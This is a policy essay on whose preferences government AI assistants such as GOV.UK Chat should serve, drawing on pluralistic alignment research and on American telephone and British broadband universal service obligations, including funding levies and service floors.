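# Whose preferences a government's AI assistant should serve, and what universal service obligations suggest

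## Government AI assistants, competing preferences and universal service

A government assistant is a conversational AI system that a public body offers the public for information or transactions. Users type a question in ordinary language about a tax code, driving licence or benefit, and the system writes an answer. Greece launched its assistant, mAigov, in 2023. According to the OECD's *AI in Government*, it works in 25 languages, helps people navigate more than 1,300 digital services and has responded to over 1.6 million queries. Portugal's assistant works in 12 languages. Britain officially launched GOV.UK Chat in the government's smartphone app in May 2026, and the United States followed in September with a website, America.gov.

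The people who use, fund, run and govern a government's AI assistant want different things from it. A benefits claimant may want to know how to get the most the rules allow, while the ministry would like a short answer that stops her from phoning. A minister may want the rules described favourably. Most users read the national language and have no reason to think about those who don't. Whose preferences the assistant should follow is partly a question about AI design and partly an older question about public services. For much of the past century, regulators of telephones and other networks have had to decide what providers owe to customers they would rather not serve.

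### How an assistant produces an answer

Governments and vendors publish little about how most of these systems work. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) found that public documentation on commercial chatbots for government is limited or missing, and that systematic assessments of their effects are scarce. GOV.UK Chat is an exception, because its builders at the Government Digital Service, the British government's digital unit, have described most of its parts.

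A government's AI assistant is built on a general-purpose language model, which a company trained for all kinds of customers. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that Britain's technology department (DSIT) published in October 2025, identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and notes that the government did no training of its own. So the government did not choose the model's tone, caution or leanings. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cited several studies in which language models skewed towards male, white, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives.

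An elected government can, however, bring its preferences into an assistant before anyone uses it, by choosing which models to buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to procure only "truth-seeking and ideologically neutral" models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). GovExec (2025) reported that a senior official told reporters the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, would probably turn this order into contract language.

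GOV.UK Chat draws on official text through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model as material for the answer. The team started with more than 700,000 pages and filtered them down to about 100,000, mainly to remove documents likely to hold personal data, but also to drop content unsuited to a chatbot. It then split the remaining pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. A second model converts each passage and the question into strings of numbers that represent their meaning, so the search can find close matches even where the wording differs. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a further step, in which a weighting scheme moves some types of document up the list of results and others down.

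The choice of sources affects what a government assistant tells its users. GOV.UK Chat draws only on government guidance, which is the government's own account of the law, so it does not use a charity's handbook that interprets a rule more generously than the guidance does.

The model also sorts each question before answering. It responds differently to greetings, questions that official guidance can answer, and requests for advice, which are handled separately because the service "does not attempt to provide advice", according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, reports that a government design team read the conversation logs of a similar system and found that when it answered immediately, it could misinterpret what people needed and lead them into dead ends.

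The model also receives hidden instructions, called the system prompt. In GOV.UK Chat, these direct the model to rely only on the retrieved guidance and to write in the house style. If the guidance does not fully cover a question, the user gets a partial answer that points to the nearest relevant page.

GOV.UK Chat filters both questions and answers. Pattern-matching rejects any question that contains a telephone number, an email address or a card number, and another check looks for attempts to trick the system into breaking its rules. After the model drafts an answer, another call to a language model checks it against a numbered list. The list covers personal data, advice on anything illegal and "political rhetoric", according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a page for developers last updated in April 2026. The detailed rules are kept in a private repository. This is reasonable for security,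 because people can evade a filter more easily once they have read it, but it also means that citizens cannot find out what is classified as political by their government's software.

Finally, the choice of what to measure affects whose preferences the assistant serves, because a team improves what it measures. The Government Digital Service judged each version on six criteria: whether answers were faithful to the guidance, relevant, accurate, complete, consistent, and safe for the government's reputation. None of the six covers whether answers are equally good for different groups of users. DSIT entered "N/A" under "data completeness and representativeness" in its record.

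So far GOV.UK Chat only informs people, and DSIT lists no appeals route for it, reasoning that the tool makes no decisions. That reasoning will weaken once assistants act, because a user can check an answer against the linked page, but a mistake in a form completed for her is already part of her claim. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* sets out plans for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as filling in forms, completing applications and booking appointments. Their use would be optional, and a national rollout could begin in late 2027. Anthropic describes a first version for jobseekers. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that forms and applications are promised on America.gov by early 2027.

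### The parties and one claimant's request

Economists describe this kind of situation with the principal-agent model, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent and problems arise when the agent's goals or information differ from the principal's. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies the model to AI and adds that an AI system usually has many principals at once. Some build, deploy, regulate or use it, and others are only affected by it. A system can be well aligned with one principal and badly aligned with another, so calling it "aligned" means little without naming the principal. A government assistant has at least seven.

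| Party | What it tends to want | Where its influence enters |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The right outcome, soon, in a form she can follow | The wording of her question |
| The elected government | Its policies carried out, and explained in its own terms | Law, guidance, purchasing rules |
| The agency | Fewer calls, fewer errors, no scandal | Hidden instructions, sorting, filters |
| Taxpayers | Correct payments at low cost | Budgets |
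| The majority of users | Fast, accurate answers to common questions | Usage figures and average scores |
| Minorities | The same quality in another language, format or channel | Rights law and complaints |
| The vendor | One product for many customers, and no embarrassment | Training of the model |

A hypothetical claimant is 52, has lost most of her hearing, and reads Punjabi more easily than English. A back injury has just ended her work as a cleaner. She asks an assistant built like GOV.UK Chat what she can claim and whether she should apply now or wait for her last wages. She would like the answer in simple Punjabi. She also asks whether it is right that sick people have to prove they are looking for work, and adds her mobile number so that somebody can text her.

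The filter rejects her whole message because it contains the number. This protects her privacy and keeps the agency from holding data it doesn't want, but she wanted contact. When she tries again without the number, her question about what she can claim goes through. Her question about whether to apply now or wait is a request for advice, which the agency has good reason to avoid giving, since a wrong recommendation could cost her money and cause a scandal. A welfare adviser would consider it the most useful question she asked.

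The user's wish for an answer in Punjabi conflicts with the budget and, less visibly, with the preferences of the majority. If only one user in a thousand writes in Punjabi, the average accuracy score will hardly change when the translated answer omits a condition for the benefit. Her remark about sick people may also trigger the filter for political content, which would remove one sentence of the reply or all of it, depending on how the engineers wrote the rule.

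DSIT expects the chatbot to free frontline staff for complex cases, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Her case is complex, and she can't use an ordinary telephone line. Every other party could be fairly content with this exchange.

The City of Amsterdam has measured such a conflict. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, built a set of tests for choosing language models for Dutch government work. They first asked seven members of an advisory board of the city's own experts to score ten values from 1 to 5. Inclusion ranked highest, and six of the seven gave it the maximum score. The team also put similar questions to users of the city's internal chatbot. The 429 who replied ranked quality and factuality first by a wide margin and placed inclusion well below where the experts had.

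Samson and colleagues did not investigate the cause. They suggest that users focused on finishing a task may not yet be aware of the wider risks. It is just as possible that people already well served by a tool have little reason to think about inclusion. The team used the survey mostly to confirm that it had missed nothing important, so the experts' priorities shaped the tests. The users surveyed were civil servants, and the public might answer differently. Still, the case shows that following users' preferences can conflict with protecting a minority, and someone then has to choose between them.

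### Entitlement, manner and contested values

The claimant's message combines what the law entitles her to, how the state serves her, and a question of values on which citizens disagree. Much of the confusion about whose preferences should count comes from treating these three alike.

When a government's AI assistant tells people whether they are entitled to a benefit, preferences should have almost no effect on the answer. The law sets the conditions, and they do not change because the claimant wants to qualify, the ministry wants to save money or most voters think the benefit is too generous. Voters and ministers have had their say through the legislature, and they can have it again by changing the law. A hidden instruction to mention the benefit only when users ask for it by name would cut spending without a vote. The claimant can properly decide whatever the law leaves to her, such as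 whether to claim.

Benefit rules are full of words like "reasonable", and officials have discretion in applying them. An assistant that follows the guidance is therefore following the agency's reading of the law, which a court may not share. Where a court might disagree, the assistant should tell the user that this is the agency's reading and how to challenge it.

The manner in which an assistant communicates includes language, reading level, speech or text, pace and channel. The user's own preference should weigh most here, because she knows what she can read and hear, and her choice has little effect on other people beyond the expense. Each added language does cost money, because a team has to test it separately. If simplifying a sentence removes a condition of entitlement, the condition has to be restored.

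The Amsterdam board took inclusion to mean that a model should respond consistently whatever the user's gender, religion or origin. That is the right test of equal treatment when deciding who qualifies for a benefit, but not when deciding how to communicate with users, because the same page of official Dutch is useful to a fluent reader and useless to a beginner.

No fact or statute settles whether sick people should have to look for work. The claimant can't demand that the state agree with her, and the majority has no good claim to have official software press its view on her while she is trying to pay the rent. It is harder to say whether the government may use the assistant to promote its own view. Ministers routinely defend their policies and are entitled to. But an assistant speaks for the administration to someone who can't take her claim to a competing ministry, which is a reason for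 restraint. The objection is that unelected people, either the vendor or a team of civil servants, will decide what counts as neutral. A filter that blocks the topic may also block an explanation of what the job-search rule requires.

The sorting can itself be political, because whoever does it decides much about whose preferences count. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* lists the transgender community among the topics that the July 2025 order treats as diversity, equity and inclusion. A transgender claimant who asks which name and sex to enter on a form is asking about procedure, but a cautious vendor might train its model to treat the question as ideological. Similarly, a person who needs Punjabi sees the choice of language as a matter of manner, while a government may see it as a statement about the nation.

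### Pluralistic alignment and its three forms

AI developers commonly train models with human feedback. People rate answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Sorensen and colleagues objected that this fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement as noise. Their 2024 paper distinguished three forms of pluralistic alignment, the attempt to design AI that serves people whose values differ, and researchers still use its names for them.

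Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a contested question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. An assistant that worked this way would tell the claimant why some people think job-search rules for the sick are fair, why others think them cruel, and what positions lie between.

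The weak point is the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable opinions. If it is too wide, the model gives crank opinions the same prominence as serious ones. In a government assistant, the state would also be deciding which criticisms of its own policies are reasonable.

Steerable pluralism means that a user can ask the system to adopt a perspective or manner, and its answer must faithfully reflect that request. The claimant's request for simple Punjabi is an example from government service. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example closer to values. The model is asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and it has to reason from a perspective that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility.

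Much depends on who controls the assistant. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats an organisation's own policy as the target for alignment, and in a deployed assistant the agency's hidden instructions come before anything the user types. The paper also reports that in one domain, models that differed widely in how closely they followed the organisation's way of deciding produced about equally accurate outputs. An agency that checks only final answers could miss the difference.

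Distributional pluralism means matching the spread of a model's answers to the spread of views in a population. If 70% of residents favour a proposal, about 70% of the model's answers should favour it. A department could use such a model to predict how the public will respond to a draft claim form before it pays for a survey. But the model would be bad for answering claimants, who would usually get the majority's opinion and sometimes the minority's. Sorensen and colleagues say that this randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

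Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a model can match a population's overall preferences while misrepresenting the groups within it, including minorities. If two groups are equal in size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A, the population splits evenly. A model that reverses those two figures also produces an even split, although it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. An error about a small minority barely changes the total even if no other error offsets it. If the second group makes up 5% of the population, a 60-point error about its members shifts the total by three points.

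For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani separate what a model should do with disagreement from whose preferences define success. Their survey, which covers work up to October 2026, found 29 works that specified both. The few on Overton pluralism all used an undivided population as their reference, and none tested whether a range of answers covered the views within a particular country or subgroup.

For the claimant, steering suits the manner of service, and the Overton form suits contested values, provided someone can set the window fairly. Distributional models are better suited to back-office work. None of the three should be used to settle her entitlement, where there is either one right answer or a legal dispute about it. They also can't determine how many languages a government should support, how good the answers in each must be, or how much to spend. Methods that combine many people's preferences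 into a single rule could help set these priorities, but the government would still need a view of what each person is owed.

### The universal service comparison

Telecommunications law has a partial answer in the universal service obligation, a legal duty to offer a defined basic service to everyone in a territory at an affordable price, including people who are unprofitable to serve. According to *Universal Service*, a page from NTIA, the US federal agency for telecommunications policy, the term used to mean "plain old telephone service" at reasonable rates for the majority of households, so even the traditional version did not cover everyone. NTIA describes this traditional concept as "in transition" as technology and the industry change.

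A universal service obligation needs a coverage mandate, which defines whom the provider must reach, and a service floor, which is the minimum quality every user must receive. It also has a net cost, which is the provider's extra spending because of the obligation, minus the benefits the obligation brings the provider. Other customers, competitors or taxpayers must bear that cost, and the obligation has to settle which.

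Universal service is a promising comparison because the economics look similar. In a telephone network, connecting the last farmhouse costs much more than connecting the first customers. Similarly, an assistant can answer common questions in the national language cheaply, but it costs more to serve people who speak a rarer language, cannot see the screen or have no smartphone. These people are hard to see in averages, and a provider left to itself has little reason to look for them. A universal service obligation addresses this by setting a minimum for each person, whatever the majority would have chosen.

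The three questions are also awkward for existing assistants. GOV.UK Chat launched only in a smartphone app. When a reader asked under the launch announcement what was available to people without a smartphone, the Government Digital Service replied that they could still use the ordinary website and that it planned to explore a web version. This only partly answers the question of coverage, since someone who struggles with the website may need a human channel, meaning a telephone line, office or letter service staffed by people and kept open alongside the digital one. An average accuracy score does not set a floor, because it can be high even if a claimant who writes in Punjabi gets poor answers. A ministry that has no figure for the net cost of serving her properly can call that cost too high without having to show it.

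The comparison has a serious limit because legislators designed universal service to provide access. A telephone company has to connect the farmhouse and keep the line clear, but it isn't responsible for what callers say to each other. A government assistant, however, writes one side of the conversation. A service floor can require that its answers in Punjabi be as accurate as its answers in English, which covers much of the manner of service and part of entitlement. It doesn't address how the assistant should reply when a user asks whether the rules are right.

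## American telephone service and who pays for universal coverage

### From one network to every home

"Universal service" began as AT&T's slogan for a telephone monopoly. When Theodore Vail returned as the company's president in 1907, independent companies ran about half of US telephones. Rival networks in the same town often refused to connect, so a shopkeeper who wanted to hear from all his customers had to rent two telephones. Vail wanted one company to run a single network, and AT&T soon advertised the idea as "One System, One Policy, Universal Service".

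Milton Mueller, a scholar of communications policy, argued in his history *Universal Service* (1997) that Vail used the phrase to mean interconnection, in which any subscriber can call any other. Vail wasn't promising a telephone in every home, let alone a subsidised one. On Mueller's account, people came to interpret the phrase as that promise in the 1970s, when AT&T was defending its monopoly and warned that competition would end cheap local service.

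The Communications Act of 1934 only partly fits this account. Congress gave the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) the goal of making wire and radio service available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States", a phrase Judge Edith Brown Clement quotes in the Fifth Circuit's *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026). That goal was coverage, whatever Vail had meant. But Congress didn't define a basic service in 1934 or set up a fund to pay for one.

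People still confuse the two meanings of "universal." Greece's mAigov is universal in Vail's sense because it offers many services through one chat window, and so is GOV.UK Chat for anyone who has the app. A ministry can truthfully call such a system universal even when many residents can't use it.

Vail's subscribers also had a selfish reason to want other people to get telephones, because each new subscriber was one more person to call. Users of an AI assistant don't benefit from one another in this way. Someone who asks about her driving licence in English gains nothing when a stranger gets a good answer in Punjabi, so it is harder to argue that she should, as a user, help pay for the Punjabi service.

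### Deciding what counts as basic

Congress wrote the modern American obligation into section 254 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It defined universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services", which the FCC must set periodically as technology changes. Under the text that OpenJurist reproduces, the commission must consider how far a service:

- is essential to education, public health or public safety;
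- has attracted a substantial majority of residential customers through their own market choices;
- is already in use on carriers' public networks;
- is consistent with the public interest, convenience and necessity.

The FCC has to weigh these tests together, so a service can qualify even if it is weak on one. Its first list of supported services, in 1997, included single-party lines, touch-tone dialling and access to emergency services. In 2011 it replaced the list with a broader category of voice service that any technology could provide, and in 2016 it extended its discount for poor households to broadband.

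Suppose a legislature applied the same tests to a government assistant. Information about benefits is plausibly essential to the claimant with the back injury, although the American list includes education, health and safety but not income. The assistant is essential only if she has no other way to get that information, so an agency can make its assistant essential by closing the telephone line. A sensible rule would require an agency that closes a human channel to give everyone who relied on it a replacement they can use.

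The majority test, which asks whether most households already subscribe to a service, works poorly for a government assistant. Households paid for touch-tone telephones because they wanted them. People can't choose among competing government assistants, and they may use one heavily only because the agency has stopped answering its calls. Their use would be much better evidence of what they want if the agency still staffed its telephone line properly.

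This test lets the majority's choices define the service, then extends that service to people whom companies would rather not connect. That suits a farmer who wants the same telephone as everyone else but needs a longer wire to get it. It does much less for minorities who need a different service. When the FCC applied section 254 in 1997, several groups asked it to add principles for disabled users and for minorities. It declined both requests, leaving disability to section 255, a separate accessibility rule, and saying that it would not extend support to groups that Congress had not identified (Federal Register, 1997). If the claimant's income was low enough, she would have qualified for a discount on a telephone line. Because she can't hear, she would also have needed relay services to use it, and a separate fund pays for those.

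An AI assistant passes the deployment test because several governments already run one. The test is meant to stop regulators from making everyone pay for technology that may not work, and agents that fill in claims would probably still fail it. The public-interest test is too broad to rule much in or out.

Taken together, the tests support a duty to provide usable official information and a way to complete a claim more than they support a duty to provide a chatbot. A duty defined by the task also stays current for longer. A service does well on the majority test only after most households have adopted it, so people who depend on the obligation tend to get new technology late. That delay was tolerable for telephones, but a minimum requirement that named a particular model or type of assistant could be out of date before the agency finished buying the assistant.

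### Hidden subsidies and the levy

For most of the twentieth century, American regulators let AT&T charge some telephone customers more than it cost to serve them and others less, instead of imposing a universal service charge. Long-distance callers covered part of the cost of local lines, and city customers helped pay for rural ones.

An invented example shows how the hidden subsidy worked and why it broke down. A company has 90 city customers who each cost $20 a month to serve and 10 rural customers who each cost $80. It charges everyone the average, $26. A rival that serves only the city can charge $22 and still make a profit. If the rival takes half of the city customers, the first company's average cost rises to about $31. Charging that much would make the rival's offer even more attractive, so the subsidy can last only while the company has a monopoly.

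Congress opened the industry to competition in 1996 and replaced this arrangement with what the Supreme Court called "explicit transfer payments". Every carrier of interstate services, including a rival that serves only the city, must now pay into the Universal Service Fund and may pass the cost on to its customers. The fund authorised about $8.45 billion of support in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *USF Spent $8.4 billion in 2025* (2026). A private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), bills the carriers and distributes the money.

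Each quarter the FCC sets a contribution factor, the percentage of their revenue that carriers must pay. If *R* is the amount the fund has to raise and *T* is the carriers' projected revenue from interstate and international services to end users, then:

**contribution factor = R ÷ [(T − R) × 0.99]**

The FCC subtracts *R* because carriers bill customers for the levy and count the proceeds as revenue. Without the subtraction, they would pay a levy on the levy. The 0.99 allows for the 1% expected to go uncollected.

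The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) shows the full calculation. The fund needed $2.003 billion, and carriers expected revenue of $7.222 billion. The difference is $5.219 billion, and 99% of that is $5.167 billion. Dividing $2.003 billion by $5.167 billion gives 38.77%, which the FCC rounds up to 38.8%. A customer with $10 of interstate charges could therefore pay up to $3.88 more.

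The money went to four programmes:

| Programme | What it pays for | Raised in the third quarter of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Cost | Carriers' networks in rural and other expensive areas | $1,079 million | 53.9% |
| Schools and Libraries | Discounted connections | $551 million | 27.5% |
| Lifeline | A monthly discount, usually $9.25, for low-income households | $190 million | 9.5% |
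| Rural Health Care | Connections for rural hospitals and clinics | $183 million | 9.1% |

The factor rose to 42.0% in the fourth quarter, according to USAC's *Announcements* (2026). Most of that increase came from falling revenue. USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base for the Fourth Quarter* (2026) put projected revenue at $6.910 billion, 4% less than in the previous quarter. The formula implies that the fund needed about $2.03 billion, an increase of 1%. If the fund had needed the same amount as in the previous quarter, the factor would still have risen to 41.3%.

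The third-quarter figure was also lower than it would otherwise have been, because the FCC had told USAC to use $125 million of unspent money to reduce what the Schools and Libraries program needed. Without that reduction, the formula gives 42.3%, which matches the analyst Billy Jack Gregg's prediction, as reported in Randall's *Inside the race to rewrite the USF before phone bills explode* (2026).

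The proposed contribution factor for the first quarter of 2027 is 48.3%, the third record in a row (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*). It was 32.6% at the start of 2023 (USAC, *Contribution Factors*). The fund now focuses much more on broadband than on voice, but the levy still falls on voice (Broadband Breakfast, 2025, *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026*). Each increase gives customers another reason to move their calls to services outside the levy, which shrinks the revenue and pushes the factor up again. Designers of a levy on a newer service should expect people to look for untaxed substitutes.

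### What the money achieved

Telephones became nearly universal. According to census figures, about 35% of American households had one in 1920 and 41% in 1930. The share fell during the Depression, then reached 62% in 1950 and passed 90% by 1970. Most of this growth came before Lifeline, which began in 1985, and all of it came before the explicit levy. The hidden subsidies were in place for part of the period, but households were also getting much richer, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

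Jerry Hausman, Timothy Tardiff and Alexander Belinfante suggest in *The Effects of the Breakup of AT&T on Telephone Penetration in the United States* (1993) that the main hidden subsidy may even have been counterproductive. They examined the years after 1984, when regulators moved some costs from long-distance calls back to the monthly charge. Lower long-distance prices attracted more households than the higher monthly charge drove away, because people deciding whether to keep a telephone considered the whole bill.

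High-cost support looks weak by the same measure. Gregory Rosston and Bradley Wimmer, in *The "State" of Universal Service* (2000), estimated that ending it would reduce subscriptions only very slightly, since most rural households would pay more before giving up their telephones. But this argument about price doesn't cover remote places where the subsidy may be the only reason a company built a line at all.

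Most households that receive the Lifeline discount would probably have had a telephone without it. In *FCC Should Evaluate the Efficiency and Effectiveness of the Lifeline Program* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the FCC had never evaluated whether the discount achieved its goals. Research the GAO reviewed suggested that several households received the discount for each one that subscribed because of it. If the ratio were eight to one, a monthly discount of $9.25 would cost $74 a month for each household it added.

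Daniel Ackerberg and colleagues were more favourable in *Estimating the Impact of Low-Income Universal Service Programs* (2014). Using census data on individual households, they found that the subsidies raised take-up among the poor, and that help with the one-off connection charge achieved more per dollar than the monthly discount. A single obstacle at the start, such as an identity check they can't complete, may likewise keep people from using an AI assistant, and removing it could be cheaper than subsidising every later conversation.

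Take-up is also too narrow a measure of success. A discount helps a family that would otherwise have kept its telephone by spending less on food, but it doesn't change the subscription statistics. And the national average hid much lower coverage among some groups, even after universal service had been official policy for decades. The GAO reported in 2006 that about 98% of American households had a telephone at the 2000 census, but only 69% of Native American households on tribal lands in the lower 48 states did.

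People dispute who pays for universal service at least as much as who benefits. The levy is the same percentage of everyone's telephone charges, and poorer people spend a larger share of their income on telephone service. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, complained that "low-income wireless callers subsidize broadband to wealthy ranchers". In *USF Contribution Factor Set at 37.0% for Q2 2026*, Reed (2026) of the advocacy group Digital Liberty called the levy a significant hidden surcharge on household bills.

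Defenders answer that a fair comparison has to include what the money buys, since poor households get Lifeline and their children use the connections at schools and libraries. This reply has some force, but Lifeline accounted for less than a tenth of the money raised in the third quarter of 2026. More than half went to High Cost, which pays carriers according to where their customers live, regardless of those customers' incomes. The defenders' stronger argument is that Lifeline's funding is more reliable. Congress funded a larger broadband discount, the Affordable Connectivity Program, through ordinary appropriations. The money ran out in 2024, Congress did not renew it, and some 23 million households lost the discount, while Lifeline, which does not depend on annual appropriations, continued.

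### The Supreme Court and the search for new payers

The levy survived a constitutional challenge in 2025. Consumers' Research, a conservative non-profit, argued that Congress had handed its power to tax to the FCC, which had then handed it to a private company. The full Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 2024 that the combination of the two transfers was unlawful. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

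American courts allow Congress to delegate power to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The challengers wanted a stricter test for taxes that would require Congress to set a rate or a maximum sum. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, found no basis for this in the court's precedents, and noted that Congress could satisfy such a test with a number too high to limit anything. She found that section 254 did limit the FCC. In it, Congress had identified whom the fund should serve and what kinds of service it could support. Congress had also required "sufficient" funding, which she read as barring the FCC from raising too much as well as too little.

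Kagan reasoned that USAC, the private company, estimates and advises while the FCC decides. She also rejected the appeals court's idea that two lawful delegations could be unlawful in combination. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that the power to decide how much to tax belongs to Congress, and that section 254 put no meaningful ceiling on what the FCC could collect.

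The dissent encouraged another challenge, as CCMI's *Battle Over Universal Service Fund Renewed in 2026* (2026) describes, and on October 15, 2026 the challengers won. This time the Fifth Circuit relied on an ordinary statute, the Government Corporation Control Act. It held that the FCC had broken the law by creating USAC without specific authorisation from Congress, and it cancelled the contribution factor for the last quarter of 2025. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, note that the ruling directly affects only that factor, but that its reasoning threatens the legal basis of USAC, which has run the fund for nearly 30 years. Neenan reports that consumer groups plan to challenge the ruling.

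Both rulings are relevant to giving a government assistant similar duties. Under the 2025 decision, a legislature can let a regulator set the amount of money if the legislature specifies who must be served and with what. The 2026 decision shows the risk of improvising the institution. A minimum standard that exists only in a digital unit's guidance is far easier to remove than one in a statute, and few people will notice its removal.

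The levy still rests on voice revenue, and efforts to reform it have so far produced only proposals. A congressional working group has been considering the fund, and by January 2026 the industry agreed that the contribution method had to change, according to CCMI. Trade groups sent lawmakers their ideas in September 2025, and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has supported charging technology companies, Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported. Keith (2026), in *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook*, wrote that large cloud and AI companies might have to pay. In August 2026, the FCC proposed changes to the fund's administration in *Maximizing Efficiencies in Universal Service Administration*.

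The argument for adding technology companies is that they profit from networks others pay to build. Because their revenue is growing while voice revenue shrinks, adding them would also bring the contribution factor down sharply. But a broader base mainly addresses the rate. High Cost money could still be badly spent, and any overspending would be easier to overlook.

### Who could pay for a government assistant

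Users could pay, but this is the worst option. A fee per question would cost people with complicated cases the most, and an extra fee for using Punjabi would charge people for not reading English. A government could instead add the cost of its assistant to the fees it already collects for passports and licences. That would revive the hidden cross-subsidy, with travellers paying for benefit claimants. The arrangement could survive because no rival sells passports, but nobody could see what the assistant cost or whether the money reached the people who were hard to serve.

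General taxation has the broadest base, and in most countries it takes account of income better than a percentage charge on telephone bills does. People can't avoid it by switching to another channel. It also suits a service in which existing users gain nothing when others join. Its weakness is that the funding can stop, which is how the Affordable Connectivity Program ended. Few people need the most expensive forms of service, so a finance ministry looking for savings can drop a language or a format without upsetting many voters. A legal minimum would help because the ministry would have to change the law first.

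The agency that runs the assistant could also pay for universal coverage, since it saves money when people stop telephoning. Suppose, with invented figures, that answering a common question costs almost nothing and saves the agency $5 by replacing a call. An answer in a rarely used language also replaces a call but costs $12, including testing, so the agency loses $7 each time. If it judges each language separately, it will leave this one out. But if 10 in every 1,000 conversations are in that language, the agency gains $4,950 on the others and loses $70 on these, which is the net cost of the obligation. The agency can easily afford this, since it still comes out $4,880 ahead.

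This is a good reason to require agencies to spend part of their savings on the people who are expensive to serve. But those people are unevenly distributed. A welfare office has many more of them than a vehicle licensing authority, and an office that had to cover the whole cost alone would be tempted to make itself hard to find. A common pool would reduce that temptation. Each agency could pay in according to how many conversations the assistant handles for it, and draw out according to the cost of serving its users. The history of the contribution factor suggests that the charge should cover every automated channel. If only chatbot conversations count, agencies will route people through web forms and automated telephone menus instead.

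A government could make vendors pay by writing contracts that require accurate answers in every supported language, and formats that disabled people can use, all for a single price. Vendors would then spread the cost across their customers. This is another hidden cross-subsidy, and it will last only if every bidder faces the same terms. Otherwise the company that skimps on testing will offer the lowest price and win the contract.

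The way a government pays matters as much as the price. A vendor on a flat fee saves money each time a user gives up, such as when a conversation in Punjabi ends after one useless reply. Payment per user tempts vendors to add users improperly. Lifeline carriers receive their subsidy for each subscriber, and the FCC banned one of the largest providers from the programme after finding widespread violations, including moving people back after they had switched to a competitor, according to Law360's *FCC Pulls Major Provider From Lifeline, Citing Violations*. Paying for each conversation in a minority language would likewise give a vendor a reason to inflate the number of conversations. A government would do better to pay for claims that people complete correctly, and to have somebody other than the vendor check them.

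Taxpayers should provide most of the money, because an assistant's users have no special reason to subsidise each other and the whole public has an interest in people understanding the laws that apply to them. The vendor should still pay to correct its own errors, because otherwise it would earn a second fee for fixing, say, a wrong answer it gave in Punjabi.

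## British broadband and how a service floor is set and capped

Britain's broadband obligation sets one number for how good the service must be and another for how much should be spent to bring it to one more person. A rule about who pays for universal service leaves both questions open. The government legislated in 2018 to give homes and businesses a right to request decent, affordable broadband. Ofcom, the communications regulator, put the right into effect in March 2020 by imposing conditions on KCOM, which serves the area around Hull, and BT, which serves the rest of the country.

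### The floor and the right to request it

Ofcom's *Delivering the broadband universal service* lists the technical parts of the floor:

- a download speed of at least 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s);
- an upload speed of at least 1 Mbit/s;
- no more than 50 customers sharing the same capacity;
- a delay short enough for voice calls to work properly;
- at least 100 gigabytes of data a month.

Both speeds are "sync" speeds, the rate at which the equipment on the line connects, and a laptop in the home may get much less. An assistant has a similar gap between how well its model performs in Punjabi tests and how well it answers a user's hurried, misspelled question.

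There is also a price limit, now £59.60 a month, which affects eligibility as well as bills. BT does not have to connect a household if any provider already offers it a service that meets the floor for less than the limit, so a higher limit can leave fewer people eligible. A household is also ineligible if a publicly funded scheme will reach it within a year. BT has 30 days to check eligibility, according to Ofcom, and then 12 months to make the connection.

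Ofcom stressed in *High excess costs under broadband USO* that the obligation "is not a broadband rollout programme" and that BT builds each connection in response to an eligible request. Few people make such requests. BT's (2025) monthly figures for October 2024 to March 2025 add up to 816 requests, at a time when Ofcom counted 58,000 homes and businesses without decent broadband.

A right to request service would work even less well for a government assistant than for broadband. A claimant who reads Punjabi would first have to learn, probably from a page in English, that she could ask for help in Punjabi. People can tolerate a year's wait for a broadband cable, but that is too long for someone whose wages have just stopped. An agency should therefore offer its supported languages before anyone asks.

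### The £3,400 cap

BT must pay for the work up to £3,400 per premises. If the work costs more, the household can pay the difference or do without. A household whose connection costs £5,000 must therefore pay £1,600, while a neighbour whose connection costs £3,300 pays nothing towards the work. The cap takes no account of income, so a £1,600 charge that is a nuisance to one household may be more than another can afford.

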